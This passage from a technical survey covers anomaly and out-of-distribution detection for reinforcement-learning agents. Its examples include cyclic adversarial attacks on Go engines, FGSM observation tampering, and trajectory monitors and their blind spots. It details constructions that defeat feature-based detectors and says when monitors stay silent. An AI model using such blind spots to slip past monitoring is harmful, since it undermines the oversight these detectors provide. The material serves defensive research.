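A consistency rule can detect such an error if it changes the feature responsible. Wu's comparison of closed and opened rings comes close to this. If the stones are doomed in both versions, the two positions should have about the same value, and a large difference reveals the mistake without any search. But someone has to know that opening the ring doesn't change the stones' fate, and has to think of testing closed rings. That test became obvious only after the attack, unlike rotation, which is an obvious test because the board's symmetry is part of the game.

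## Novelty and density scores for single states

All the signals so far are computed from an engine's values or moves, so they may all fail when its network and search are confidently wrong in the same way. A novelty score ignores the value and measures how much a position differs from the training data. It could flag a ring-shaped group simply because such groups are rare in self-play.

Almost every middle-game position in Go is new, so a usable score has to treat some different positions as similar. It does this by describing each position with a limited set of features. Closing a ring of stones can therefore affect the score only if it changes those features.

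### Two boards with the same local patterns

Suppose the features in a score for 9-by-9 boards are the number of stones of each colour and how often each 3-by-3 pattern appears. In the two positions below, B is a black stone, W is a white one and a dot is an empty point.

```
Closed ring             No closed ring
. W . B B B . W .       . W . B B B . W .
. W . B . B . W .       . W . B . B . W .
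. W . B . B . W .       . W . B . B . W .
. W . B B B . W .       . W . . . B . W .
. W . B . B . W .       . W . B . B . W .
. W . B . B . W .       . W . B . B . W .
. W . . . B . W .       . W . B B B . W .
. W . B . B . W .       . W . B . B . W .
. W . B . B . W .       . W . B . B . W .
```

The black stones at the top of the left board form a closed ring around two empty points, while the ring on the right board has a gap. Each board has 19 black stones and 18 white ones, a normal count after 37 moves without captures. Both boards contain the same 3-by-3 patterns, each the same number of times.

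J stands for a row where black stones join the two black columns, V for a row with two separate black stones, and C for a row where the left stone is missing. The left board is J V V J V V C V V and the right board is J V V C V V J V V. Two V rows separate each J or C from the next, so a window three rows high contains at most one J or C. Swapping the second J with the C therefore moves some patterns up or down the board but doesn't change how many of each there are.

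Any score computed from these features is therefore the same for both boards. If positions like the right-hand one are common in training, the board with the closed ring also gets an ordinary score, even if only one training position in a thousand contains such a ring. Adding one feature for whether the black stones form a closed ring would separate the boards. In real Go, small rings are common because they make eyes, so the feature would have to be more specific, such as a large ring around enemy stones.

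Larger windows don't solve the problem, because with more V rows the same construction works on a 19-by-19 board for windows of up to 6 by 6. A deep network can do better, because each layer combines patterns from the layer below until its features cover the whole board. But it will compute whether a ring is closed only if doing so helped during training.

### Pseudo-counts

A density model learns to assign a probability to every state, including states it has never seen. A pseudo-count turns this into an estimate of how often the agent has, in effect, visited a state. Let ρ be the state's probability under the model, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on that state once more. If the model were a simple table with N visits to this state out of n in total, then ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

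N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If one more example raises the probability from 2% to 2.97%, N is 2 and the state is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, N is 196. An alarm could use 1/√N as its score, so that rarely visited states score highest.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation doesn't need a density model. A fixed network f, with random weights, turns each state into a list of numbers. A second network g learns to reproduce those numbers on the training states, and the score is its remaining error,

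‖g(s) − f(s)‖².

The error should be small near the training states and larger elsewhere. Because f is deterministic, chance events in the game don't add to the error, so the score mainly measures epistemic uncertainty.

It is difficult to make g learn f on the training states without learning it everywhere. If g generalises too well, unfamiliar states also get a low error, and if it is too weak, familiar ones get a high error. The scores also depend on f's random features. If f only adds up its responses to 3-by-3 patterns across the board, the two boards above get identical outputs and so identical scores.

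### From exploration bonus to alarm

Researchers developed pseudo-counts and random network distillation to help agents explore during training. When rewards are rare, an agent acting at random may never find one, so it gets a bonus for reaching states with a high novelty score. If the score wrongly marks a familiar state as new, the agent visits it and the model trains on it, which shrinks the bonus and corrects the error.

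An alarm has no such correction, so its model must stay frozen. If the model kept learning after deployment, an opponent could repeat the same attack until the positions became familiar, and the alarm would weaken while the value estimate stayed wrong. Computing a pseudo-count requires a training step to find ρ′, so the program would have to undo that step after each measurement.

An exploration bonus measures a state's novelty against everything the agent has seen, including the poorly played games from early in training. The final value network may have forgotten much of that data, so an alarm should measure novelty against the data that the final network learned from. The alarm also needs a threshold with a known false-positive rate, whereas an exploration bonus only has to be larger for more novel states.

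### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses a state x into a short code E(x), then rebuilds it with a decoder D. Training makes the result match the original on familiar states, and the detector score is

‖x − D(E(x))‖².

The autoencoder's short code cannot represent every possible input, so the autoencoder should reconstruct unfamiliar states poorly. But it may still reconstruct an unfamiliar state well if that state consists of familiar parts.

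Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use a diffusion model instead, which learns to remove noise. Their method, DOSER, adds random noise ε of scale σ to a state s and asks the network d for the original:

score = ‖s − d(s + σε, σ)‖.

A second network does the same for actions and also receives the state in which the agent would take the action. Computing a score takes one pass through the network.

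The error depends on how much noise is added. The output of DOSER's network is partly a copy of its noisy input, with a weight of 0.25 / (σ² + 0.25), where σ is the noise level. At the lowest level, σ = 0.02, the weight is 0.998, so the network nearly copies any input, however strange, and the error is small. At the highest, σ = 80, the weight is almost zero, and the network has to base its output on what is typical in the data. DOSER draws the noise level at random, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues recommend using several levels for robustness.

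A version for Go might hide some stones and have a model predict them. A missing stone in a long black chain would be easy to predict from its neighbours, so a ring of stones could get a low error even if the model had seen very few rings.

### Distance in a network's hidden features

The agent's own network already turns each position into a list of hidden features h(s), which the program can compare with the features of training positions. The Mahalanobis distance is

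D(s) = √[(h(s) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(s) − μ)],

where μ is the average of the training features and Σ their covariance matrix. It measures each deviation relative to normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A change of 0.5 in the first gives a distance of 0.5, while the same change in the second gives 5.

With a single average, a position halfway between typical openings and typical endgames could look very familiar even if no training position resembles it. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by storing the features of many training positions and measuring the distance from h(s) to the k-th closest one. It needs more memory and must search the stored features at each move.

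Scaling by the covariance may not help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis method by gradually replacing its fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The model fit the training data worse, but its detection of foreign data improved steadily. A model's fit to its training data is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects foreign data.

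Another problem in Go is that the features come from the network whose judgement is in doubt. Opening the ring removes KataGo's false evaluation, so at least some of its features must respond to the ring closing. But closing the ring may make the group's features resemble those of ordinary safe groups, in which case the distance to the training data could fall rather than rise.

### Tests on unfamiliar states and actions

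The 2021 benchmark by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro is an early record of how results vary with the disturbance, though it didn't test the scores described here. In CartPole, the ensemble's best AUROC over five trials was 0.993, and its average was 0.883. The benchmark also corrupted images in the video game Pong, where the ensemble's best AUROC rose from 0.647 to 0.831 as Gaussian noise increased. It fell from 0.910 to 0.841 as motion blur increased, and from 0.823 to 0.634 as pixelation increased. Blur and pixelation remove detail, which may include some of what made the images unusual to the networks.

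DOSER is a method for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. These agents tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the dataset. DOSER uses its diffusion score to find these actions during training and lowers the estimated value of those it classifies as harmful.

To test the detector, Wang, Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 state-action pairs from a standard collection of simulated robot data. They made an unfamiliar copy of each pair by adding Gaussian noise to the action, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on familiar data.

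| Noise added to the action | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.2% | 0.86% | 0.964 |
| 1 | 96.6% | 0.86% | 0.998 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.86% | 1.000 |

Actions in these tasks normally lie between −1 and 1, so noise of scale 5 mostly produces commands far outside the legal range, which a simple range check would catch. The first row is the most informative because it shows that a score with an AUROC of 0.964 can still miss two in five unfamiliar actions at a strict threshold.

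In its main experiments, DOSER uses thresholds between the 60th and 99th percentiles, depending on the task. At the 60th percentile, an alarm would go off about 60 times in a game with 150 decisions. False alarms matter less during training, because each one adds at most an unnecessary penalty.

The test provides little evidence about adversarial states. It scores only actions, although DOSER also has a detector for states. Random noise is also easier to detect than a sequence of legal moves by an opponent. In a simpler navigation task, Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that the diffusion score separated familiar from unfamiliar pairs better than an ensemble, dropout or an autoencoder, but they show this only with heat maps.

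DOSER also classifies unfamiliar actions as beneficial or harmful. It predicts the next state and treats the action as beneficial if that state is familiar and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the state after the best familiar action. On two of three datasets for a simulated running robot, clearly more of the unfamiliar actions counted as beneficial than as harmful, so an alarm for every unfamiliar action would often go off needlessly. But DOSER's rule relies on the agent's value estimates, so a Go agent that wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe could classify the moves that complete it as beneficial.

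### When foreign data look more likely

An even simpler alarm uses a density model and flags any state with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. They trained a flow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Then they tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

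Likelihood is given here in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.46 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 2.39 on the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the house numbers had an advantage of about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit doubles the likelihood. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

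Two other kinds of density model behaved the same way, and averaging five separately trained flows didn't help. A model trained on house numbers does give lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10, so the effect isn't symmetric. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) that the effect arises particularly when the out-of-distribution data are simpler than the training data.

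### Competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues explained part of the effect by the spread of the data. The house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they lie near the centre of the distribution, where the density is high. If a model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, out-of-distribution data with mean 0 and variance 0.25 get a higher average log density than the model's own samples. The difference is (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 nats per dimension, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 dimensions. Consistent with this explanation, making images greyer raised their likelihood.

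In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general explanation, that the most likely inputs need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads. That sequence is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails, but it turns up only about once in 38,000 runs of 100 flips. Nearly every run has about ten tails, because there are so many such sequences.

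Later work has disputed this. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes two rival explanations. The first is that the fitted model contains errors. The second is that low-level features shared by different image collections dominate the likelihood, so what the image shows has little effect on it.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that poor fit can't be the only cause, because a flow trained on clothing gave its own generated images lower likelihoods than digits. They attribute this to regions that have high density but so little volume that the model almost never generates anything from them. In their example, most of the probability lies in a thin sheet and a tiny share δ lies in a distant needle. With a width of 1, a thickness of 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the density at the needle's centre is about ten times that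 at the sheet's, even though only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle.

These explanations are compatible. A model's reliance on local features could explain why it assigns high density to out-of-distribution images, and the small volume those images occupy could explain why it never generates them.

### Repairs

In the scores below, a higher number means that the input x is more suspicious, and p(x) is its likelihood under the model.

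| Repair | Score | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | \|−log p(x) − H\| | Flags likelihoods far from the training average in either direction; H is the average of −log p on training data |
| Likelihood ratio | log p_b(x) − log p(x) | Cancels general background statistics, using a model p_b trained on distorted data |
| Complexity correction | −log₂ p(x) − L(x) | Allows for simple images being easy to predict; L is the compressed file size in bits |
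| WAIC | Variance of log p(x) minus its average | Penalises disagreement within an ensemble of density models |
| Likelihood regret | log p_x(x) − log p(x) | Measures how much the likelihood improves when the model adapts to x, giving p_x |

Likelihood regret resembles a pseudo-count. When ρ and ρ′ are both tiny, the formula for N reduces to 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1), which depends on how much the model learns from one more example rather than on the likelihood. Pseudo-counts may therefore avoid part of the paradox, but they still can't distinguish states that the density model treats as the same.

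Kamkari and colleagues propose a repair of their own. It flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if the model's density around it varies in unusually few directions, as it does along the needle. They compared several methods by AUROC:

| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 | Trained on clothing, tested on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.063 | 0.987 | 0.073 |
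| Likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.666 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.771 | 0.939 |
| Diffusion reconstruction error | 0.876 | 0.984 | 0.970 |
| Likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.987 | 0.951 |

Reversing the likelihood alarm would raise 0.063 to 0.937 but lower 0.987 to 0.013, and a defender doesn't know in advance which kind of foreign data will appear. The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction both lost accuracy on the SVHN model, where plain likelihood works well, so testers who try only the well-known failures of plain likelihood would miss this loss.

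The last row somewhat overstates the method's performance. The method has two thresholds, and its AUROC uses the best pair for each false-positive rate, which nobody could choose without seeing the foreign data. With CIFAR-10 as training data and celebrity faces as foreign data, its AUROC was only 0.655. The reconstruction method did about as well overall, but it used a separate network already trained to compare images.

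More recent work remains sceptical of likelihood-based repairs. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that all five repairs in the first table discard much of what the model has learned by reducing its response to one or a few numbers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that a modern diffusion model can also fail badly as a detector. Reconstruction error may not be fully independent of likelihood. On data from a mixture of four normal distributions, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between DOSER's score and the true negative log-likelihood.

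Go positions are discrete, so a density model would give them actual probabilities and the argument about volume wouldn't apply in the same form. The paradox could still occur, since one of the models that Nalisnick and colleagues tested also predicts discrete pixel values. A model that predicts each point from its neighbours might predict the large areas of one colour in a cyclic attack more easily than an ordinary close fight, and so assign the attack a higher likelihood than normal play. A typicality test could catch this if the likelihood were unusually high. It would miss a position with average likelihood, which the closed ring on the 9-by-9 board would have if the model relied on local patterns.

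## Monitoring whole trajectories and their dynamics

A novelty score for single states would be low for a lander hovering above its pad even if gravity had just doubled, because its position and speed at that moment are ordinary. The change appears only in how the lander moves next. Trajectory monitors look for such changes in a sequence of states and actions, and raise an alarm when the states no longer follow one another as they did in training.

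### What a sequence adds

An agent's inputs depend on each other, unlike the test pictures in most image benchmarks, because each action helps determine the next state, and that state determines the next action. A small fault can therefore lead the agent step by step into states it would never otherwise have reached. Neighbouring inputs also resemble each other, so 150 positions from one game contain much less information than 150 from different games, and false alarms tend to come in runs.

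Some faults leave every single state looking ordinary. Changed physics alters the link between a state, an action and the next state. When a sensor drifts, each reading can stay within its normal range while the error grows steadily in one direction. Nasvytis and colleagues add noise that is correlated over time, such as dust on a camera lens, which distorts a whole series of readings in the same way. They model it as

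Y_t = φ · Y_{t−1} + ε_t,

where Y_t is the noise at step t, ε_t is fresh random noise and φ sets how much of the last error carries over. At φ = 0 the errors are independent, and at φ = 0.95 each one is nearly a copy of the last. In their tests the noise is present from the start of the episode and keeps the same magnitude throughout. Only its correlation changes partway, so a detector that scores one reading at a time has almost nothing to find.

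### Predicting the next state

The most direct monitor learns a transition model from normal episodes and compares its predictions with what happens. Haider and colleagues introduced a leading example in 2023, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). In the version that Mittag and colleagues describe, M networks each receive the current state s and the action a, and each outputs a normal distribution over the next state. The program draws K samples from each distribution, and the score is the squared distance from the observed next state s′ to the nearest sample:

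score = min over m and k of ‖s′ − ŝ(m,k)‖².

Suppose a lander is falling at a speed of 1.0 and fires its main engine. The samples for its next speed run from 0.75 to 0.85, but the observed speed is 1.1. The score is the squared distance to the nearest sample, (1.1 − 0.85)² = 0.0625, which might be many times the normal level even though 1.1 is an ordinary speed. Where several outcomes are plausible, the score is low if the observed outcome is close to any one of the samples.

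In their later study of transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues train a second model that runs backwards and estimates the previous state from the next one. The raw score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods,

i_t = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a).

Some transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and the subtraction was supposed to cancel that shared difficulty. The program then compares i_t with its mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at the same time step of normal episodes,

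z_t = |i_t − μ_t| / σ_t,

and averages the last 20 values of z. It raises an alarm when the average exceeds the 95th percentile for normal episodes.

The subtraction did not help. A version with only the forward model had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC by 0.040, including the action raised it by 0.010, and comparing each step with its own baseline raised it by 0.009. The two-model detector outperformed PEDM most on the weakest faults, with an AUROC of 0.923 versus 0.827.

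### A threshold with a guarantee

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a conditional variational autoencoder, which reconstructs the next state from a random code and the current state. The action is not a separate input because the agent's policy determines it. Five of these networks score every transition, again by reconstruction error.

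They set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that turns a set of normal scores into a promise about error rates. Suppose that ten normal transitions have these errors, in ascending order:

0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.52, 0.80.

Now an eleventh normal transition arrives. If the eleven errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new one has the same chance of taking each of the eleven ranks. It exceeds 0.80 only if it is the largest, which has a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. It exceeds 0.52 if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2/11, or 18.2%. For a false-positive rate of at most α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, where

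k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For α = 20%, k is 9 and the threshold is 0.52. For α = 5%, k is 11, but there are only ten scores, so none of them can serve as the threshold. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 scores.

The guarantee limits the false-positive rate if new normal scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores. The limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a higher rate. The guarantee doesn't cover how often anomalies raise an alarm, because the calibration set contains no anomalies.

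Prashant and colleagues claim a different guarantee, a true-positive rate of 1 − δ. Their threshold is the score at position δ · n in ascending order, and they raise an alarm if all five errors are at or above it. With the ten scores above and δ = 0.2, the threshold is the second-smallest score, 0.14. At that threshold, a single network would raise an alarm for 9/11, or 82%, of normal transitions. An anomalous transition with an error of 0.12 would still go undetected, and if every anomaly had such an error, the true-positive rate would be zero.

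The claim holds for one network if anomalous errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones. But then the guarantee is only that anomalies raise alarms at least as often as normal transitions do, which is also true of an alarm that goes off at random. With five networks, even this can fail. If each error exceeds the threshold 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five exceed it only 33% of the time. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed true-positive rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce false positives.

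The detector itself did fairly well in tests in four simulated environments, with 1,000 unaltered and 1,000 altered episodes in each. For altered physics and disturbed actions, its AUROC was between 0.733 and 0.814, higher than PEDM's in all four. For rarely visited states, such as unusually high speeds, the AUROC was between 0.771 and 0.936. These AUROCs don't depend on δ, so they don't test the guarantee.

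Exchangeability is also doubtful when the calibration scores come from successive steps of the same episodes. A tester can avoid this problem by recording only the highest score from each episode. If the ten numbers above were the highest scores from ten separate games, the probability that a new normal game ever exceeds 0.80 would be at most 1/11. This bound is more useful than a rate per move because it limits how many normal games are interrupted.

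### Statistics of a short window

DEXTER, a detector by Nasvytis and colleagues, scores recent states without making predictions. It treats each dimension of the last ten states, such as height or speed, as a separate time series and computes 794 statistics for each, including extremes, autocorrelations and frequency content. DEXTER trains one isolation forest per dimension to score these statistics, then averages the scores. An isolation forest is a set of random trees that split the data until each point is alone, which takes fewer splits for unusual points.

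A variant, DEXTER+C, accumulates evidence with a cumulative sum (CUSUM):

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā),

where A_t is the current score and Ā is the average score in normal episodes. Suppose normal scores average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a fault raises the average to 0.45. One score can't reveal this. After 20 steps the fault has added about 1.0 to the sum, while chance variation contributes about 0.45 if the scores are independent.

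DEXTER+C sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the highest sums from normal episodes, aiming for false alarms in 1% of them. A conformal guarantee at this level would need at least 99 normal episodes. The published pseudocode resets the sum at zero during deployment but not during calibration. If the program does the same, the threshold is too low and more than 1% of normal episodes will raise an alarm.

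Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep DEXTER's isolation forests but replace the 794 statistics with two. One is the mean, which the abstract describes as a mean over the episode but which the algorithm takes over a ten-step window. The other measures how similar the latest reading x₁₀ is to the nine before it:

k = s · exp(−Σ (x₁₀ − x_i)² / σ²).

The constant s is 1.5, and they tune σ on a separate set of 100 episodes. The table gives each detector's average AUROC, computed from their published results:

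| Test | Settings | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the observations becomes correlated | 12 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Noise in the states becomes correlated | 12 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Altered actions, body mass or forces | 20 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

DEEDEE's reported gain of about five percentage points over DEXTER is the difference in the first row. In the last row DEEDEE is slightly behind, though two of DEXTER's figures there, 0.85 and 0.88, are higher than the 0.71 and 0.73 that Nasvytis and colleagues reported for the same settings. The claimed saving of about 600 times in computation is in training time. Training on 45 episodes of 100 steps took about two seconds for DEEDEE, four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

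That saving matters for a robot that acts many times a second, but it would matter less in Go. Mittag and colleagues found that DEXTER took up to 117 milliseconds to score each step for states with 128 dimensions. At the same rate per dimension, scoring a board of 361 points would take about a third of a second, which is short compared with a search of thousands of visits on ordinary hardware.

### Why two statistics can be enough

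Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise although neither statistic measures correlation directly. A calculation suggests that it does so because correlation changes both statistics a lot. If the noise has a variance of 1, the mean of ten readings has a standard deviation of 0.32 when the errors are independent, because they largely cancel, and 0.92 when φ = 0.95, because they hardly cancel. The sum of squared differences in the second statistic averages 18 for independent errors but only about 3.9 for correlated ones.

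The faults in these suites mostly shift the level of the readings or change how smoothly they vary, and two well-chosen statistics capture much of both effects. In the first test, the similarity statistic alone averaged 0.82, slightly above DEXTER with all its features. A high score on such a suite is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned the environment's dynamics.

Simple statistics do worse when a fault changes the effect of an action. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on four of the five severe faults, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. Nasvytis and colleagues found the same division, with DEXTER beating PEDM on nine of ten minor faults and losing to it on nine of ten severe ones. When the actions in CartPole were severely offset, PEDM with a cumulative sum raised the alarm after 1.1 steps and DEXTER+C after 52.8. But when the observation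 noise in CartPole was strong and became correlated from one step to the next, DEXTER+C took about 15 steps and PEDM about 199, close to the episode limit.

### OOD-RL-Bench in full

Mittag and colleagues ran all the tests in their July 2026 benchmark on a single LunarLander policy. The lander's state has eight numbers, and there are four engine commands. They trained each detector on 30 normal episodes and tested it on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. An episode lasts up to 500 steps and the fault starts at step 166, which leaves at most 334 steps to detect it. If a detector never raises the alarm, its delay is recorded as 334 steps.

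| Fault | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | Its mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings shift and spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
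| Engine command sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movements larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Movements grow larger over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The time-series detector is a simpler relative of DEXTER, and the kernel density detector estimates how common each state was in training. Both do well when the readings themselves become unusual. They also do well on the stuck engine because the lander soon ends up in strange states, so the density score detects the consequences of the fault rather than the fault itself. Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one was a normal state a few steps earlier.

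The next table ranks the detectors over all nine faults. The false-positive rate is for a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | False-positive rate | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
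| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

PEDM ranks first by AUROC but last by detection delay because its alarm threshold is the highest score among held-out normal transitions. Faulty steps usually score higher than normal steps at the same time step, but they seldom exceed that threshold. When movements were larger only while the main engine fired, PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes.

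The Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, shows why the comparison has to use matching time steps. Its scores rise towards the end of any episode. When the testers labelled the last two-thirds of normal episodes as faulty, it reached an AUROC of 0.812. On faulty episodes, its AUROC was 0.901 when they compared late steps with early ones, but 0.539 when they compared late steps with the same steps of normal episodes.

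The later study by Mittag and colleagues used ten policies in each of six environments and found this kind of drift in eight of fifteen detectors. Its main averages cover only four faults because the others could not be varied in a controlled way in every environment. Three of the four alter only the recorded readings. The averages leave out late readings and action-dependent changes, the hardest faults for LunarLander, and this probably helps explain why the best average AUROC rose to 0.958.

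Delays also fell, to an average of 12.5 steps for PEDM and 11.1 for the two-model detector, partly because all detectors but one now used a threshold that about 5% of normal steps exceed. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps, independently each time, would have an average delay of 19 steps. A delay of 11 is therefore less impressive than it seems, and delays are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Over 150 decisions, the same threshold would produce seven or eight false alarms.

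### What remains in a board game

These studies used control tasks and simple video games, so we can only infer what they imply for Go. A model that predicts the board after a given move is always right in Go, even during a cyclic attack. In Prashant and colleagues' terms, the attack is "state-based" because the agent reaches states it rarely met in training while the environment works as before.

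Only the opponent's reply is uncertain. If the monitor counts the reply as part of the transition, the transition model becomes a model of the opponent. A natural score is then the surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability the engine's policy assigns to the move played. A move with a probability of 30% scores 1.2, and one with 0.1% scores 6.9. A cumulative sum of these scores could rise early in a cyclic attack, because the adversary opens with odd, inferior moves.

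The monitor's score would also rise against any beginner. The tester could add beginners' games to the calibration set, but then an adversary that plays at a beginner's level would look normal. The engine's win probability doesn't separate the adversary from a beginner either, because it is above 99% for most of the game against both. Until shortly before the capture, such a monitor can't distinguish a cyclic attack from an easy win against a weak player.

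The unusual part is the kind of position that develops. Mittag and colleagues included a detector for this situation, in which an agent enters unfamiliar states while every transition remains predictable. It measures the Mahalanobis distance of each state and action from the normal average. It ranked tenth of fifteen, and adding it to the two-model detector did not improve performance. But the four faults did not isolate the case it was meant for, so these results give little evidence of how it would perform in Go.

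DEXTER or DEEDEE could in principle treat each point on the board as a time series, but averaging over the whole board would hide a local danger. If 20 points around a ring each scored 0.3 above normal, the average over 361 points would rise by only 0.017. Tracking the number of liberties of each large group would be more promising. In a cyclic attack, the opponent slowly surrounds a big group while the engine plays elsewhere, so the count should fall over many moves without a response. Engines also sacrifice groups, so the monitor would have to check whether the engine still predicts that the stones will survive.

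Delay is less of a problem here than in the lander tests. In the game described at the start, White made more than 50 moves between starting to surround the ring and Black's last chance to save it, so Black would still have time to respond even after a delay of 30 opponent moves.

A conformal threshold based on the highest score in each game could limit false alarms, but only for opponents like those in the calibration games. For example, a threshold set on self-play would give no guarantee against human beginners. Measuring the share of cyclic attacks that the monitor catches would require testing it on games that contain them.

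## Detecting tampered observations

A detector that catches random sensor faults may miss deliberate tampering of the same size. Random faults don't depend on how the agent uses its readings, but an attacker who controls the readings can choose the errors that do the most damage. An attacker who knows about the detector can also choose errors that keep the anomaly score low.

### An attack on the observation alone

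*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives the threat in its usual form. The true state s_t produces an observation o_t, the attacker adds a perturbation δ_t, and the agent acts on the sum:

o′_t = o_t + δ_t, a_t = π(o′_t), s_{t+1} ~ P(· | s_t, a_t).

Each entry of δ_t is at most ε in absolute value. The attacker does not change the state s_t, so the next state differs only because the agent chooses a different action. The attack in that work needs only recordings of safe runs of the task, and no knowledge of the robot's controller.

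If someone tampers with an agent's observation, the agent's value estimate can be accurate for the false observation but wrong for the true state. For example, a Go engine given a false board may evaluate that board perfectly, so low predicted error or agreement between networks doesn't show that the estimate is right for the real board.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, trace the problem to 2017, when Huang and colleagues, and at the same time Kos and Song, attacked game-playing agents with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction most disturbs the network's choice, and the agents' performance collapsed. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), an agent that normally won the video game Pong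 21–0 lost 0–21 when FGSM changed each pixel by at most 0.01, about 1% of the brightness range. Small errors do so much damage partly because they compound along a trajectory, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

One response is to train agents to withstand tampering. A Pong agent trained with a method by Zhang and colleagues, on perturbations of up to about 0.004, still won 21–0 under all five attacks tested when perturbations were limited to 0.01. It lost heavily under all five at 0.02. According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhang and colleagues also found that a single best policy may not exist when the attacker perturbs observations optimally. Detection is the alternative when the attacker can make larger changes than the trained agent can withstand.

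### Predicting the current frame

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, use the fact that an agent's past frames and actions largely determine what it should see next. A prediction model takes the last few frames and actions and produces an expected frame x̂. The agent's policy then processes both x̂ and the received frame x, and the detector score is

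D = Σ_a |π(a | x̂) − π(a | x)|.

If the policy gives "up" a 90% probability and "down" 10% on the predicted frame, but 20% and 80% on the received one, D is 1.4 out of a maximum of 2. Because D compares actions instead of pixels, it is sensitive to tiny changes that alter the decision, and a blurry prediction of the background does no harm. After an alarm, the agent can act on the predicted frame.

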